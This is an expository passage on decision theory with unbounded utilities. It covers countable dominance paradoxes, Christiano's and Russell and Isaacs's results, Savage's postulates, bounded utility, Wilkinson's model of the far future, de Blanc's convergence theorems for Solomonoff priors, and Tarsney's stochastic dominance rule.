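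The derivation also depends on completeness. An agent who leaves T unranked against every guaranteed amount violates neither symmetry principle, because the argument shows only that T is neither better nor worse than 1/5. So an agent who ranks every lottery, considers only the chances of each prize, and cares only about the spacing of outcomes would be mistaken to value T at anything other than 1/5. Ana can reject the third condition without contradicting herself, but her preferences are then unusual and depend on something her utilities do not measure.

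## Do freely chosen values undermine the case for expected utility?

Freely chosen values undermine the case for expected utility for anyone who thinks that learning something should never lead an agent into a foreseeable loss. Countable dominance is the rule that a mixture of infinitely many lotteries, each worse than X, is not better than X, and the same with "better" and "worse" swapped. Every value for the tripling lottery, T, violates this rule, even the 1/5 that symmetry supports. Some decision theorists conclude that utility must be bounded. Others give up countable dominance or rank fewer lotteries, but both options also have drawbacks.

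### Two ways to pair the prizes

We can treat T as a lottery whose prizes are smaller lotteries. Suppose we pair 1 with −3, 9 with −27, and so on. In each pair the first prize is twice as likely as the second, so the first pair is a 2/3 chance of 1 and a 1/3 chance of −3, which averages −1/3. Later pairs have lower averages. Suppose instead that we leave the 1 by itself and pair −3 with 9, −27 with 81, and so on. Every average is then at least 1.

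| First arrangement | Chance | Average | Second arrangement | Chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −3 | 3/4 | −1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 9, −27 | 3/16 | −3 | −3, 9 | 3/8 | 1 |
| 81, −243 | 3/64 | −27 | −27, 81 | 3/32 | 9 |

Each part has at most two prizes, so Ana and Ben agree about its value. In the first arrangement, every part is worse than any amount above −1/3, so countable dominance requires T to be worth at most −1/3. In the second, every part is better than any amount below 1, so T must be worth at least 1, which contradicts the first requirement.

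Longer groups make the conflict worse. The first nine prizes average about 7.9. If we pair the remaining prizes, the next pair averages 6,561 and later pairs average more, so T must be worth at least 7.9. By lengthening the first group, we can raise this lower limit above any number or reduce the upper limit below any number. An agent who accepts countable dominance in this form must therefore leave T unranked against every guaranteed amount.

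Ana, who values T at 7, can lose money because of this. She buys T for 6. Someone tosses the coin out of her sight and tells her only which pair of the first arrangement contains her prize. Whichever pair it is, she now holds a lottery with an average of −1/3 or less, so she gives it away for nothing and has lost 6. An agent who values T at 1/5 could buy it for 0.1 and lose that amount in the same way.

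Ben, who values T at −2, loses through the second arrangement. If he holds T, he will pay 1 to get rid of it. When he learns which part contains the prize, he sees that T is worth at least 1 and pays 0.5 to get it back. He then holds T again but has lost 1.5.

Finitely many trades could not exploit Ana when she made them all before learning anything. She is also safe if the question has finitely many answers. Suppose she learns only whether the prize is in the first pair, the second pair or a later one. She values these cases at −1/3, −3 and 125, and their weighted average is 7. If the answer is "a later one", she keeps the lottery. Her extra value remains in the last case however many pairs the question distinguishes, but there is no last case if it distinguishes all of them.

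### Christiano's impossibility results

In 2022 Paul Christiano proved several results of this kind using only an agent's preferences between lotteries, without assuming that lotteries have numerical values. Replacing real utilities with infinite numbers therefore does not avoid these results. Each one assumes an endless series of outcomes whose importance grows quickly enough, and a rule about infinite mixtures. One outcome is more than twice as good as another, relative to some baseline, if the agent prefers an even chance of the first outcome or the baseline to getting the second outcome for certain.

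| Version | Outcomes | Rule for infinite mixtures | Other premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Each is more than twice as good as the last | Replacing every part with something better improves the mixture | No two lotteries are each better than the other |
| Strong | Good and bad outcomes alternate, each more than twice as important as the last | If every part is better than some outcome, so is the mixture, and likewise for worse | No two lotteries are each better than the other |
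| Indifference | Good and bad outcomes alternate, each exactly twice as important as the last | If every part is exactly as good as some outcome, so is the mixture | Transitivity, and an even chance of two unequal lotteries ranks strictly between them |

For the weak version, consider a lottery that pays 0, 1, 3, 9 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Replace the 0 with an even chance of 0 or 1, the 1 with an even chance of 0 or 3, the 3 with an even chance of 0 or 9, and so on. Each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than the old one. But every prize, including 0, has the same probability as before, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

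T is an example of the strong version. Every part of the first arrangement is worse than 0, and every part of the second is better than 0, so T must be both worse and better than 0. Leaving T unranked does not help, because Christiano's rule requires the mixture to be worse than 0, whereas countable dominance requires only that it be no better.

The indifference version uses prizes of 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with T's probabilities. If the prizes are paired from the start, each pair averages exactly 0, so the lottery should be as good as 0. If the 1 is left alone and the remaining prizes are paired, each pair again averages 0, so the lottery is an even chance of 1 or something as good as 0, which is better than 0. Under Goodsell's symmetry principles, the lottery is worth 1/4, although it is a mixture of lotteries that are each worth 0.

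Christiano later showed that a problem arises with good outcomes alone, even if the mixing rule requires only that improving a lottery's parts not make the lottery worse. If the probabilities fall by a third at each step instead of a half, one can build a lottery L such that a 3/4 chance of L, with the baseline otherwise, must be at least as good as L for certain. An agent who prefers a higher chance of a good thing cannot accept that.

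Christiano thinks the easiest response is to deny that utilities are unbounded. But someone whose utilities really are unbounded cannot choose to change them. Christiano suggests that such a person should stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty, and should compare uncertain situations in some way other than ranking lotteries. Christiano later became more sympathetic to giving up the first two mixing rules, and offered the indifference version because its rule seemed even harder to reject.

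The proofs do not require such a drastic step. Goodsell's ranking of all lotteries satisfies independence, stochastic dominance and both symmetry principles even when utilities are unbounded, so an agent can reject the rules for infinite mixtures and keep probabilities, finite mixtures and a complete ranking. In *Decision theory unbound* (2024), Goodsell treats such puzzles as a reason to reassess the basic principles connecting probability and value, and aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

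A more modest proposal is to suspend the mixing rules only for lotteries that are better than all their possible prizes. This would cover the St Petersburg lottery, which the rules otherwise imply is better than itself. But whatever value an agent gives T, some of its prizes are above that value and others are below, so the exception would have to cover T and similar lotteries too.

### The second St Petersburg ticket

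Russell and Isaacs argue that agents who violate such rules make the same mistakes as agents who violate expected utility theory in finite cases. Their example is Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger across town offers her $100 and another St Petersburg ticket, B, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for A. The ride there costs $50. Lin considers the two tickets equally good, so she goes.

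At the stranger's door she learns that ticket B has won $16. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home, $50 poorer than if she had never left. She would have made the same decision whatever ticket B had won, because every possible result is finite.

A more cautious Lin would predict her later choices, but Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which this also costs her money. The stranger will come to her, tell her what ticket A has won, and offer ticket B in exchange for ticket A and $100. She can pay $50 to prevent the meeting. She knows that she would accept the exchange whatever she learned about A, leaving her with B minus $100. She now considers that worse than A minus $50, so she pays to avoid the information. She would have done better to attend the meeting and refuse the exchange.

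She also cannot take advice from a friend who shares her preferences and has seen A's result. The friend would always recommend the exchange, and she would think it bad advice until she saw the result herself.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which applies when the possibilities are divided into cases that each have a positive probability. If an agent would find B at least as good as A whichever case she learned was true, she should find B at least as good now. If she would also strictly prefer B in at least one case, she should strictly prefer it now. Lin would prefer B in every case when the cases are A's possible results, but she would prefer A in every case when they are B's possible results. To follow the principle, she would have to prefer each ticket to the other.

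The finite version of this principle comes from the statistician Leonard Savage and is central to expected utility theory. Many people accept it because agents who violate it choose strategies that are certain to turn out worse than others, or pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs point out that these arguments do not depend on the number of cases. They also say that questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary. For example, no finite list covers everything someone might see when they look out of a window.

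#### Objections to the argument from losses

One could deny that an agent's choices at different times must fit together. On this view, Lin at home and Lin at the stranger's door are like two players in a game, who can each act rationally and still do badly together. Russell and Isaacs reply that this objection also removes the same support for Savage's finite principle. They also reject the advice that Lin choose a strategy at the start and keep to it, since she would then have to ignore her preferences at every later choice.

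Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe infinite problems in which every available strategy is worse than some other, so nobody can be blamed for choosing a dominated one. Lin's problem is different because she has only a few strategies, and none of them dominates staying at home.

Whether countable dominance follows from the case for expected utility therefore depends on which argument for expected utility one accepts. Russell and Isaacs concede that two common arguments, one from long-run results and one from sets of bets made at one time, do not extend so easily to infinitely many cases. Demski's argument uses sets of bets made at one time and involves only finitely many propositions. Someone who relies on it can consistently keep the averaging rule for finite mixtures, let Ana value T at 7, and reject countable dominance.

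However, Ana will still lose 6 if she buys T and then learns which pair contains her prize. She could promise herself to keep the lottery after learning the pair, but she would then hold something she knows is worth less than nothing. If she thinks such losses are harmless, she can no longer use similar losses to criticise people who violate independence in finite cases.

### Infinite values without endless growth

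A bounded utility function prevents Lin's problem. Suppose all utilities lie between −1 and 1, and staying at home has utility 0. A utility of 0.01 can double six times, to 0.64, but a seventh doubling would exceed 1. The prizes in the St Petersburg lottery, which double in utility, and those in T, which triple, would therefore soon exceed the bound.

Russell and Isaacs show that ordinary bounded utility is sufficient but not necessary. The condition they need, which they call Limitedness, forbids an infinite series of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the last relative to some baseline. It still permits infinite differences in value. Their example is Maggie, who may go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She prefers whichever lottery gives her a higher chance of the aquarium, however small the difference, and considers the park only when those chances are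 equal. No real-valued utility function can represent these preferences, but they cause none of Lin's losses.

The general theorem represents each outcome by a list of numbers between −1 and 1, which may be infinitely long. To compare two lotteries, the agent calculates the expected value of the first number on the list for each lottery. If the lotteries tie, the agent moves to the second number, and so on. A complete and transitive ranking can be represented this way exactly when it satisfies Countable Independence, the version of the Countable Sure Thing Principle for lotteries, or equivalently, when it satisfies both Limitedness and ordinary independence.

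The theorem permits some odd preferences and excludes others that look much like them. An agent may care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever. The theorem rules out the reverse order, in which each day matters infinitely more than the one before, because no day would matter most. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising and do not try to defend it by intuition.

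The same theorem shows why infinite numbers alone could not give the St Petersburg lottery a fair price. An outcome worth more than every finite amount, like the infinite future in Ord's example, is better than every prize the lottery can pay, so by dominance it is better than the lottery. Any other outcome is worse than the lottery, so no outcome, real or imaginary, is exactly as good. Russell and Isaacs prove that every lottery can be exactly as good as some outcome, possibly an imaginary one, only if the agent's preferences satisfy Countable Independence.

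### Savage's seventh postulate

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts, which correspond to gambles. The forum article *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* explains that the first six of his seven postulates provide probabilities and expected utilities for gambles with finitely many prizes, and the seventh extends the result to gambles with infinitely many.

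The seventh postulate compares a whole gamble with the individual prizes of another. If gamble f is at least as good as every prize that g could yield, then f is at least as good as g. If every prize that g could yield is at least as good as f, then g is at least as good as f. The postulate also applies conditional on any event, such as "the coin lands tails". It resembles countable dominance, but breaks a gamble down only into sure prizes.

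Savage did not realise at first that his postulates force utility to be bounded. Peter Fishburn published a proof in 1970, and Savage mentioned the result in the second edition of his book. The proof relies on a consequence of the seventh postulate, which is that two gambles must be equally good if both are at least as good as every possible outcome. This follows because each gamble is at least as good as every outcome of the other, and therefore at least as good as the other gamble itself.

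If utility has no upper limit, the St Petersburg gamble contradicts this.

1. The full gamble is better than every guaranteed amount, since it is at least as good as each of its shortened versions.
2. Now let a separate coin decide whether the agent gets the St Petersburg gamble or 0. This half chance is also better than every guaranteed amount, because the full gamble is better than twice that amount.
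3. The full gamble and the half chance of it must therefore be equally good.
4. But they differ only if the separate coin lands tails, when one gives the St Petersburg gamble and the other gives 0. Savage's earlier postulates make the full gamble strictly better.

The seventh postulate does not apply directly to T, because no moderate guaranteed amount is better than all of T's prizes or worse than all of them. It rules out T by ruling out the unbounded utilities used to construct it.

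An agent can escape by dropping the postulate. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* points out that a bookmaker who can offer only finite gambles cannot exploit her for doing so. But her utilities may then fail to describe her preferences over infinite gambles. She has the same freedom that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow, and can suffer the same losses when she learns the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers.

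#### Dominance on Savage's full domain

Bounding utility does not remove every problem from Savage's theory. Savage assumed that an agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, which presents joint work with Jingni Yang, proves that this assumption leads to violations of strict dominance.

Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. Savage's postulates then give each state probability 0, although together the states have probability 1. One gamble pays 0 in every state, and another pays 1/n in state n. For any N, the first N states together have probability 0, and the second gamble pays less than 1/N in all the others. Its expected payoff is therefore less than 1/N for every N, so it is 0. The agent is indifferent between the two gambles, although the second is better in every state.

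For larger sets of states, the proof needs an extra assumption of set theory, the axiom of constructibility. *Savage Without Monotonicity* examines the same failure and treats it as a limit on Savage's separation of beliefs from tastes. One repair is to require countably additive probabilities and let the agent rank only gambles that depend on a suitable collection of events. So even people who accept bounded utility have a reason to restrict which gambles an agent must rank.

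### Ranking fewer lotteries

The contradictions all require the agent to rank lotteries with no expected utility, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof does not. It needs a collection of lotteries that contains all its own finite mixtures, and the integrable lotteries form such a collection. An agent can therefore assign outcomes unbounded utilities and satisfy the axioms over this collection without having to rank T or the St Petersburg lottery.

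Countable dominance causes no difficulty for integrable lotteries. Suppose such a lottery is a mixture of infinitely many parts, each worse than X. The sum that gives its expected utility converges absolutely, so grouping the terms differently doesn't change the total, and the mixture has a lower expected utility than X. The two arrangements of T's prizes conflict only because regrouping the prizes changes their apparent total value.

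Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, applied this approach to Savage's theory. Wakker thinks the theory's main fault is its demand for a complete ranking of all acts, and keeps the other postulates. A new condition, truncation-continuity, selects the gambles with finite expected utility. Roughly, a gamble meets this condition if cutting off its largest gains or losses makes an arbitrarily small difference when the cut-off is far enough out. The theory covers, for instance, normally distributed utilities, which have no highest or lowest value.

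Wakker knew of no "sensible" complete ranking of the remaining gambles. Goodsell's rankings of lotteries are now candidates, but they depend on the axiom of choice and violate countable dominance.

#### A leftover freedom

Restricting the collection does not by itself make an agent follow expected utility. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, studies an agent who ranks only a limited set of acts and whose preferences are coherent, meaning that a finite combination of acts that does at least as well in every state is worth at least as much. The value of an act f then has the form

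value of f = Φ(f) + expected utility of f

where Φ is linear, never negative for an act with only gains, and 0 for every bounded act. Cassese calls the extra term a "bubble" in preferences. The agent who valued the 1.5ⁿ game at 10 instead of 3 had a bubble of 7.

This theory excludes T because Cassese assumes that an agent who can rank an act can also rank the version that keeps only its gains above some level. An agent who could rank T would then have to give a real value to T's gains alone, which dominance forbids. So the restriction removes the freedom to choose a value for T but leaves some freedom over games whose sums converge. Removing the remaining freedom requires a condition like Wakker's.

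#### What the restriction leaves out

An infinite mixture of integrable lotteries need not be integrable. The St Petersburg lottery, for example, is a mixture of guaranteed prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so an agent who can rank those prizes and understands a coin toss can understand the lottery. A theory restricted to integrable lotteries gives her no way to evaluate it. Christiano objects that excluding such lotteries is stronger than calling them improbable, because the agent then has no preferences about them even in thought experiments.

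Christiano considers an even stricter rule, which allows only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but doubts that unbounded utility would then have any clear meaning. A person might face finitely many outcomes in each decision but infinitely many possible decisions over a lifetime. That person's parents would then have faced infinitely many possible outcomes when deciding how to raise their child.

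The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes a compromise that starts with finite gambles and adds infinite ones only as limits of these, much as mathematicians extend integration from simple functions to more complicated ones. The theory assigns infinite utility to the St Petersburg gamble but excludes a version in which every other prize is a loss. Such exclusions do not mean that utility must be bounded, just as the existence of functions without integrals does not mean that the real numbers must have an upper limit.

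The post's author accepts that the St Petersburg gamble then ties with a version that pays 1 more in every case. The theory therefore gives up strict dominance where utilities are infinite. A reader raised the separate objection that some people think they have a small chance of facing one of the excluded gambles, and have preferences about it. The reader compared the theory to a voting system that avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem by refusing to count the elections that cause trouble. The author replied that any theory has to leave something out, and that one can always ask "but what if?"

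That reply works for an agent who assigns the excluded gambles zero probability. If she assigns them positive probability, her overall prospects may also fall outside the theory.

### Whether utility is open to revision

The remaining response is to bound utility, or at least to accept Limitedness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, objects that "the utility function is not up for grabs". People who value every extra year of happy life equally would misdescribe their values if they adopted a bounded function to make the theory easier.

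Defenders of bounded utility answer that a utility function only summarises preferences. If someone's preferences violate rules they accept on reflection, they have to revise something, and there is no special reason to keep an unbounded function. This answer is only as strong as the case for the rules, so it has considerable force for someone who finds countable dominance obvious but little for someone who believes it only because it resembles finite dominance.

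Bounded utility also has consequences that many people reject. Suppose an agent assigns utility 0 to immediate death and 1 − 1/2ⁿ to a life of n thousand years. Ten thousand years have a utility of about 0.99902. Every finite life has a utility below 1, so a 99.9% chance of any longer life, with immediate death otherwise, has an expected utility below 0.999. An agent certain of ten thousand years would therefore refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk of immediate death in return for a million years, or for any other finite lifespan.

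Russell and Isaacs take two similar cases from other philosophers. Vann McGee argues that a person with bounded utility must prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of utter happiness that begin far enough in the future. This assumes that the bar adds the same utility however long and happy the rest of the person's life is. The other case, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, does not need that assumption. Their Methuselah says that for any nonzero chance, however small, he would prefer that chance of enough extra years to a certain dollar. His preferences seem perfectly coherent, but if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, they require unbounded utility.

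Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* discusses a general form of this attitude, called fanaticism. It holds that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is a greater finite good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the smaller good for certain. Many people find this hard to accept in practice, since it recommends giving up something excellent for a negligible chance of something vastly better.

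Russell and Isaacs do not think intuitions of that kind settle the matter for bounded utility. In one experiment, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as other people offered to save 20,000, so intuition is a poor guide to large numbers, and perhaps equally poor for Methuselah's extra years. Russell and Isaacs admit that they find his preferences reasonable, and that they were "quite moved" by such cases before they worked out what follows from them. Given those preferences, one can build a St Petersburg lottery over lifespans that is certain to give him a finite life, yet he would give up any finite life he already had for it. Russell and Isaacs are not sure whether to reject his preferences or the Countable Sure Thing Principle, and think it reasonable to be suspicious of both that principle and Countable Independence.

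## Does the problem reach ordinary decisions?

The problem reaches ordinary decisions if an agent's uncertainty about the world already includes a lottery with no expected utility. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone will play the tripling lottery, T, with consequences she cares about. A billionth of an infinite sum is still infinite, so her overall expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, whatever she does today. There are two main arguments that agents with unbounded utilities are in this position, one about the distant future and one about simple hypotheses. Such an agent can still make many everyday choices, because the undefined part is often the same for every option.

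### The value of the distant future

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, starts from three premises about moral value:

- **Impartiality.** The value of a life does not depend on when or where someone lives it.
- **Additivity.** One outcome is at least as good as another if and only if its lives contain at least as much value in total.
- **Expected value theory.** The best option is the one with the highest expected total value.

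Total value serves as utility here and has no upper limit. If the expected total value of the future does not exist, these premises cannot rank any two options, even identical ones. In an earlier version, *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson (2022) directed the argument at longtermism, the view that the best options are often those that most improve the far future. A common defence of longtermism relies on the same three premises.

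The simplest argument is that someone might one day play the Pasadena game with lives at stake. Wilkinson does not find this conclusive, because we may know that nobody will ever play it. Ruling out one particular distribution over outcomes also seems less overconfident than ruling out an outcome.

Wilkinson's main argument uses a model of life in the period beyond our specific predictions. Life may by then have spread to separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. As the universe expands, distant clusters move apart so quickly that events in one can no longer affect another, so a local disaster cannot destroy them all. In a given period, each cluster has some chance of dying out and some chance of founding a new one, and Wilkinson assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying out. The total value is the sum of the years that each cluster lasts, multiplied by the average value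 of a cluster-year, which could be positive or negative.

Wilkinson replaces the complicated distribution that results with a simpler one, the Aquila game. The probability density of a total value v is

a / (b + |v|^(3/2))

where a and b are positive constants. For large x, the chance of a total above x is proportional to 1/√x. Totals a hundred times as large are therefore only ten times as rare, and the probability-weighted gains add up to infinity. The same is true of the losses. Making good futures more likely than bad ones changes the sizes of the two tails, but both still have infinite sums.

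The model's results depend heavily on how a cluster's chance of founding another compares with its chance of dying out. Suppose a cluster has a 2% chance of dying out in each period. If its chance of founding another is 1%, a single cluster leads to 100 cluster-periods on average. At 1.9% the average is 1,000, and at 1.99% it is 10,000. If founding is more likely than dying out, the clusters may last forever and produce infinite value, a possibility Wilkinson sets aside. So if the chances are known, tails like those of the Aquila game appear only when the two are exactly equal.

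The argument does work if the agent is uncertain about the chances. The average number of cluster-periods is 1 divided by the gap between the chances. If she spreads her belief evenly over every gap from 0 to 1 percentage point, her expected number of cluster-periods is infinite. Even a small positive probability that the model is right is enough, because mixing the Aquila game with other prospects does not produce a finite expectation. To avoid the problem, she would have to be certain of something that excludes the model, such as a fixed limit on how much life the future can hold.

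### Wilkinson's remedy

Wilkinson tests proposed repairs on simplified decisions. An agent choosing between two breakfast cereals has no evidence that either will lead to a better future, so both options give the same distribution. Saving a child adds a fixed amount to every possible total. A political campaign may make future lives more likely to be good, and a safety measure may make a long future more likely.

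Weak expectations can't rank the options in any of these cases, because the average payoff over many plays of the Aquila game doesn't settle near any value. The version of relative expectation theory that matches outcomes by rank can rank the options in the cases of the cereals, the child and the campaign. It can't do so for the safety measure, because comparing a long future with extinction means comparing the Aquila game with a guaranteed 0.

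Wilkinson proposes Invariant Value Theory as a remedy. It arranges an option's possible values from worst to best, leaves out the worst and best ends, each with probability ε, and calculates how much the rest contributes to the expected value. The option's value is the limit of this contribution as ε shrinks to 0. In the Aquila game, gains and losses cancel for every ε, so the game is worth 0. An extended version compares two options by subtracting one's values from the other's at equal ranks before trimming the ends. This version orders the options in all the test cases.

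The rule does not give T a value, because trimming probabilities of 1/12, 1/24, 1/48 and so on from each end leaves T's partial sums, which do not converge.

Invariant Value Theory also violates independence. Wilkinson replies that any theory satisfying independence must violate some other very plausible condition. Another objection is that trimming both ends equally is arbitrary. Wilkinson answers that only equal trimming gives every symmetric lottery the value at its centre. Goodsell's symmetry principles also give the Aquila game a value of 0, and they are consistent with independence.

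The remedy lets the agent rank her options again, but only by letting slight effects on the far future outweigh everything else. Suppose the campaign moves one billionth of the probability from the good half of the Aquila game to the bad half, or the other way round. By dominance, the good half is better than any guaranteed amount and the bad half is worse than any, so even this tiny shift matters more than any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory will have the same consequence.

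Wilkinson also considers avoiding the problem by counting very large totals at less than their full size. Replacing each total with its fourth root, while keeping its sign, gives the Aquila game a finite expectation, but using the square root does not. With a heavier-tailed model, even the fourth root would fail to give a finite expectation, just as Bernoulli's logarithm fails when prizes grow faster. Only a bounded function gives a finite expectation for every such model.

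### Simple hypotheses with enormous prizes

The second argument concerns an agent who considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. In the usual version, a program L bits long has weight 1/2^L. Researchers use such priors, named after Ray Solomonoff, in theoretical models of ideal learners, including the AI agent AIXI.

A short program can describe a St Petersburg game. It reads random bits as coin tosses until the first head, on toss n, and then searches through possible outcomes until it finds one with utility of at least 2ⁿ. The search always succeeds if utility is computable and has no upper limit. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 bits. The tosses add n more, so the version that stops at toss n has weight 1/2^(1,000 + n). Its outcome has utility of at least 2ⁿ, so it contributes at least 1/2^1,000 to the expected utility. There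 is one such contribution for every n, so the sum is infinite.

Past observations do not exclude these hypotheses. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* points out that a program can list everything the agent has seen so far and then do something new. The list adds a large but fixed number of bits to the program's length.

Prizes can also grow much faster than in the St Petersburg game, because a short program can calculate a huge number. Writing 1,024 into a program takes about 10 bits, which divides the program's weight by about a thousand, but the program can then produce an outcome worth 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits. Using about 20 bits divides the weight by only about a million, and the program can then produce an outcome worth 2^1,048,576, which has more than 315,000 digits. Marking where the written number ends takes extra bits, but far too few to offset this growth.

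### What de Blanc proved

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves a general result of this kind. An agent chooses an input to an unknown environment, which returns a whole number, and the agent's utility depends on that number. The expected utility of every untested input fails to converge under these conditions:

- The agent has tested only finitely many inputs.
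- Every computable environment that fits those tests has positive probability.
- Some computable function gives a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities.
- Some unbounded computable function gives a lower bound for the size of the utilities.

The prior need not be computable. Every unbounded computable utility function meets the last condition, so for such priors a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

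The proof uses the largest number that any of the first n programs produces on a given input, ignoring programs that never finish. As n grows, this maximum exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The proof turns the programs that produce these maxima into hypotheses with utilities at least as large. The lower bound on the hypotheses' probabilities is computable, so it can't shrink fast enough to offset this growth. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have utilities larger than 1 divided by their probabilities. Each adds a term of at least 1 in size to the expected utility, so the sum can't converge.

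The theorem depends on the requirement to include every computable hypothesis. In the forum discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, someone proposed a counterexample with a smaller set of possible worlds, and a reply pointed out that the theorem does not cover such sets. An agent can keep unbounded utility and finite expectations if it leaves out enough hypotheses or assigns low enough probabilities to large prizes.

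de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that interact with an environment repeatedly and care about the whole sequence of their perceptions. If a program can find sequences with arbitrarily high guaranteed utility, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If a program can also find arbitrarily bad sequences, it is undefined. De Blanc considers the focus on perceptions questionable, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves.

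Some uncomputable utility functions avoid this divergence. De Blanc's example is a sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility function has no upper limit, but its expectation is finite if the nth program on a list has weight 1/2ⁿ. With the usual weights based on program length, its expectation is infinite.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* also discusses a "leverage penalty", which would make it very improbable that one agent's decision affects an enormous number of other agents. The penalty applies only to influence over other decision-makers, so it would not exclude a hypothesis in which the decision affects a vast number of beings who can suffer or flourish but never make decisions.

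These results describe ideal reasoners, and nobody can calculate a Solomonoff prior exactly. They matter to someone with unbounded utilities to the extent that she thinks she should take every computable hypothesis seriously.

### When the background cancels

Suppose an undefined lottery lies in the background of every choice. For simplicity, let it be T, with value c, and suppose the agent adds gambles state by state. She can do nothing or take an act that leaves T unchanged and gives her an extra 1 in every state. Doing nothing is worth c and the act is worth c + 1, so the act is better by 1 whatever c is. Ana, who values T at 7, and Ben, who values it at −2, both take the extra 1.

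The same holds if the extra prize is uncertain but has a finite expected value. A half chance of an extra 4 is worth 2 to both Ana and Ben. They can therefore agree about insurance, savings and medical treatment as long as each option leaves the background unchanged in every state.

That condition is stronger than it looks. A choice of cereal may delay someone by a minute, change whom they meet, and so eventually change who is born. The agent may have no reason to think either choice will lead to a better future, so both give the same lottery over the future's value. But in a particular state, the two choices could lead to futures that differ enormously in value. An agent who distinguishes between gambles that give the same lottery may then prefer one cereal for reasons unrelated to the cereal itself. An agent who ranks only lotteries avoids this, but she needs a further principle, such as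 Goodsell's symmetry, to conclude that adding 1 to every prize is worth exactly 1.

The value of T does matter if an act changes the chance of facing it. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of T, otherwise gets 0, and can raise that chance to 51%. The improvement is worth 0.51c − 0.50c = 0.01c. The table shows whether she should pay 0.05 for it.

| Value of T | Value of a 50% chance | Value of a 51% chance | Change | Pay 0.05? |
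|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (Ana) | 3.5 | 3.57 | +0.07 | yes |
| 1/5 (by symmetry) | 0.1 | 0.102 | +0.002 | no |
| −2 (Ben) | −1 | −1.02 | −0.02 | no |

Ben would pay to avoid the change. If the alternative to T is worth d instead of 0, the change is worth 0.01(c − d). In Wilkinson's model, preventing extinction has this structure if T is a long future and d is the value of not having one.

Moving a probability of 0.01 inside T from the prize of −3 to the prize of 1 is worth 0.04 whatever c is, because the change involves only two prizes. Bending the coin so that it lands tails 51% of the time produces a lottery in a different class, so Ana and Ben each need another number to judge that change. Under the symmetry principles, it lowers the lottery's value from 0.2 to about 0.194.

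### Choosing by stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* proposes a rule for choosing without assigning any value to the background. Under this rule, an option is permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

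Taken alone, this rule is very permissive. It allows an agent to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney's main idea is that uncertainty about the rest of the world makes the rule much stricter.

A gamble that saves two lives if a coin lands heads and loses one if it lands tails does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing gives a higher chance of losing no lives. The gamble can dominate if the agent cares about the total value in the world and is uncertain about the background value, which is the part her choice doesn't affect. For any total x, winning brings the total up to at least x if the background value is below x by no more than 2. Losing drops the total below x if the background value is at least x but less than x + 1. If the background value is spread out enough, its probability density hardly changes over such short distances.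 The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching every total and dominates doing nothing.

This can happen only if the probabilities of very large and very small totals do not fall too quickly. In one example, the background has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre, and its tails fall off exponentially. The agent compares doing nothing with a gamble that loses one life with probability 1/2 and saves some number of lives with probability p.

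| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Positive expected value if p exceeds | Dominates doing nothing if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |

For ordinary stakes, dominance almost matches expected value. For the long shot, dominance requires a probability about twelve times as high as expected value does. If the agent can instead save s lives for certain, a long shot can dominate only if its probability is above roughly s divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. If s is 10 and that width is a billion lives, the threshold is about one in 100 million, however large the prize.

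Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about the world's total value is at least this wide. Under one prior from cosmology, the probability density of the universe's volume falls as the volume to the power of −5/3, which makes the expected volume infinite. If the average value of life might be positive or negative, the total value may have no defined expectation. Dominance doesn't require one, because it depends only on the probabilities.

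The proposal is less helpful when the act involves an undefined lottery. Raising the chance of T from 50% to 51% increases the chances of both large gains and large losses, so neither option dominates the other. Tarsney's theorem about sufficiently wide backgrounds does not apply here, because it assumes that the act has finitely many possible payoffs. Without a further argument for dominance, Ana may pay for the increase and Ben may pay to avoid it.

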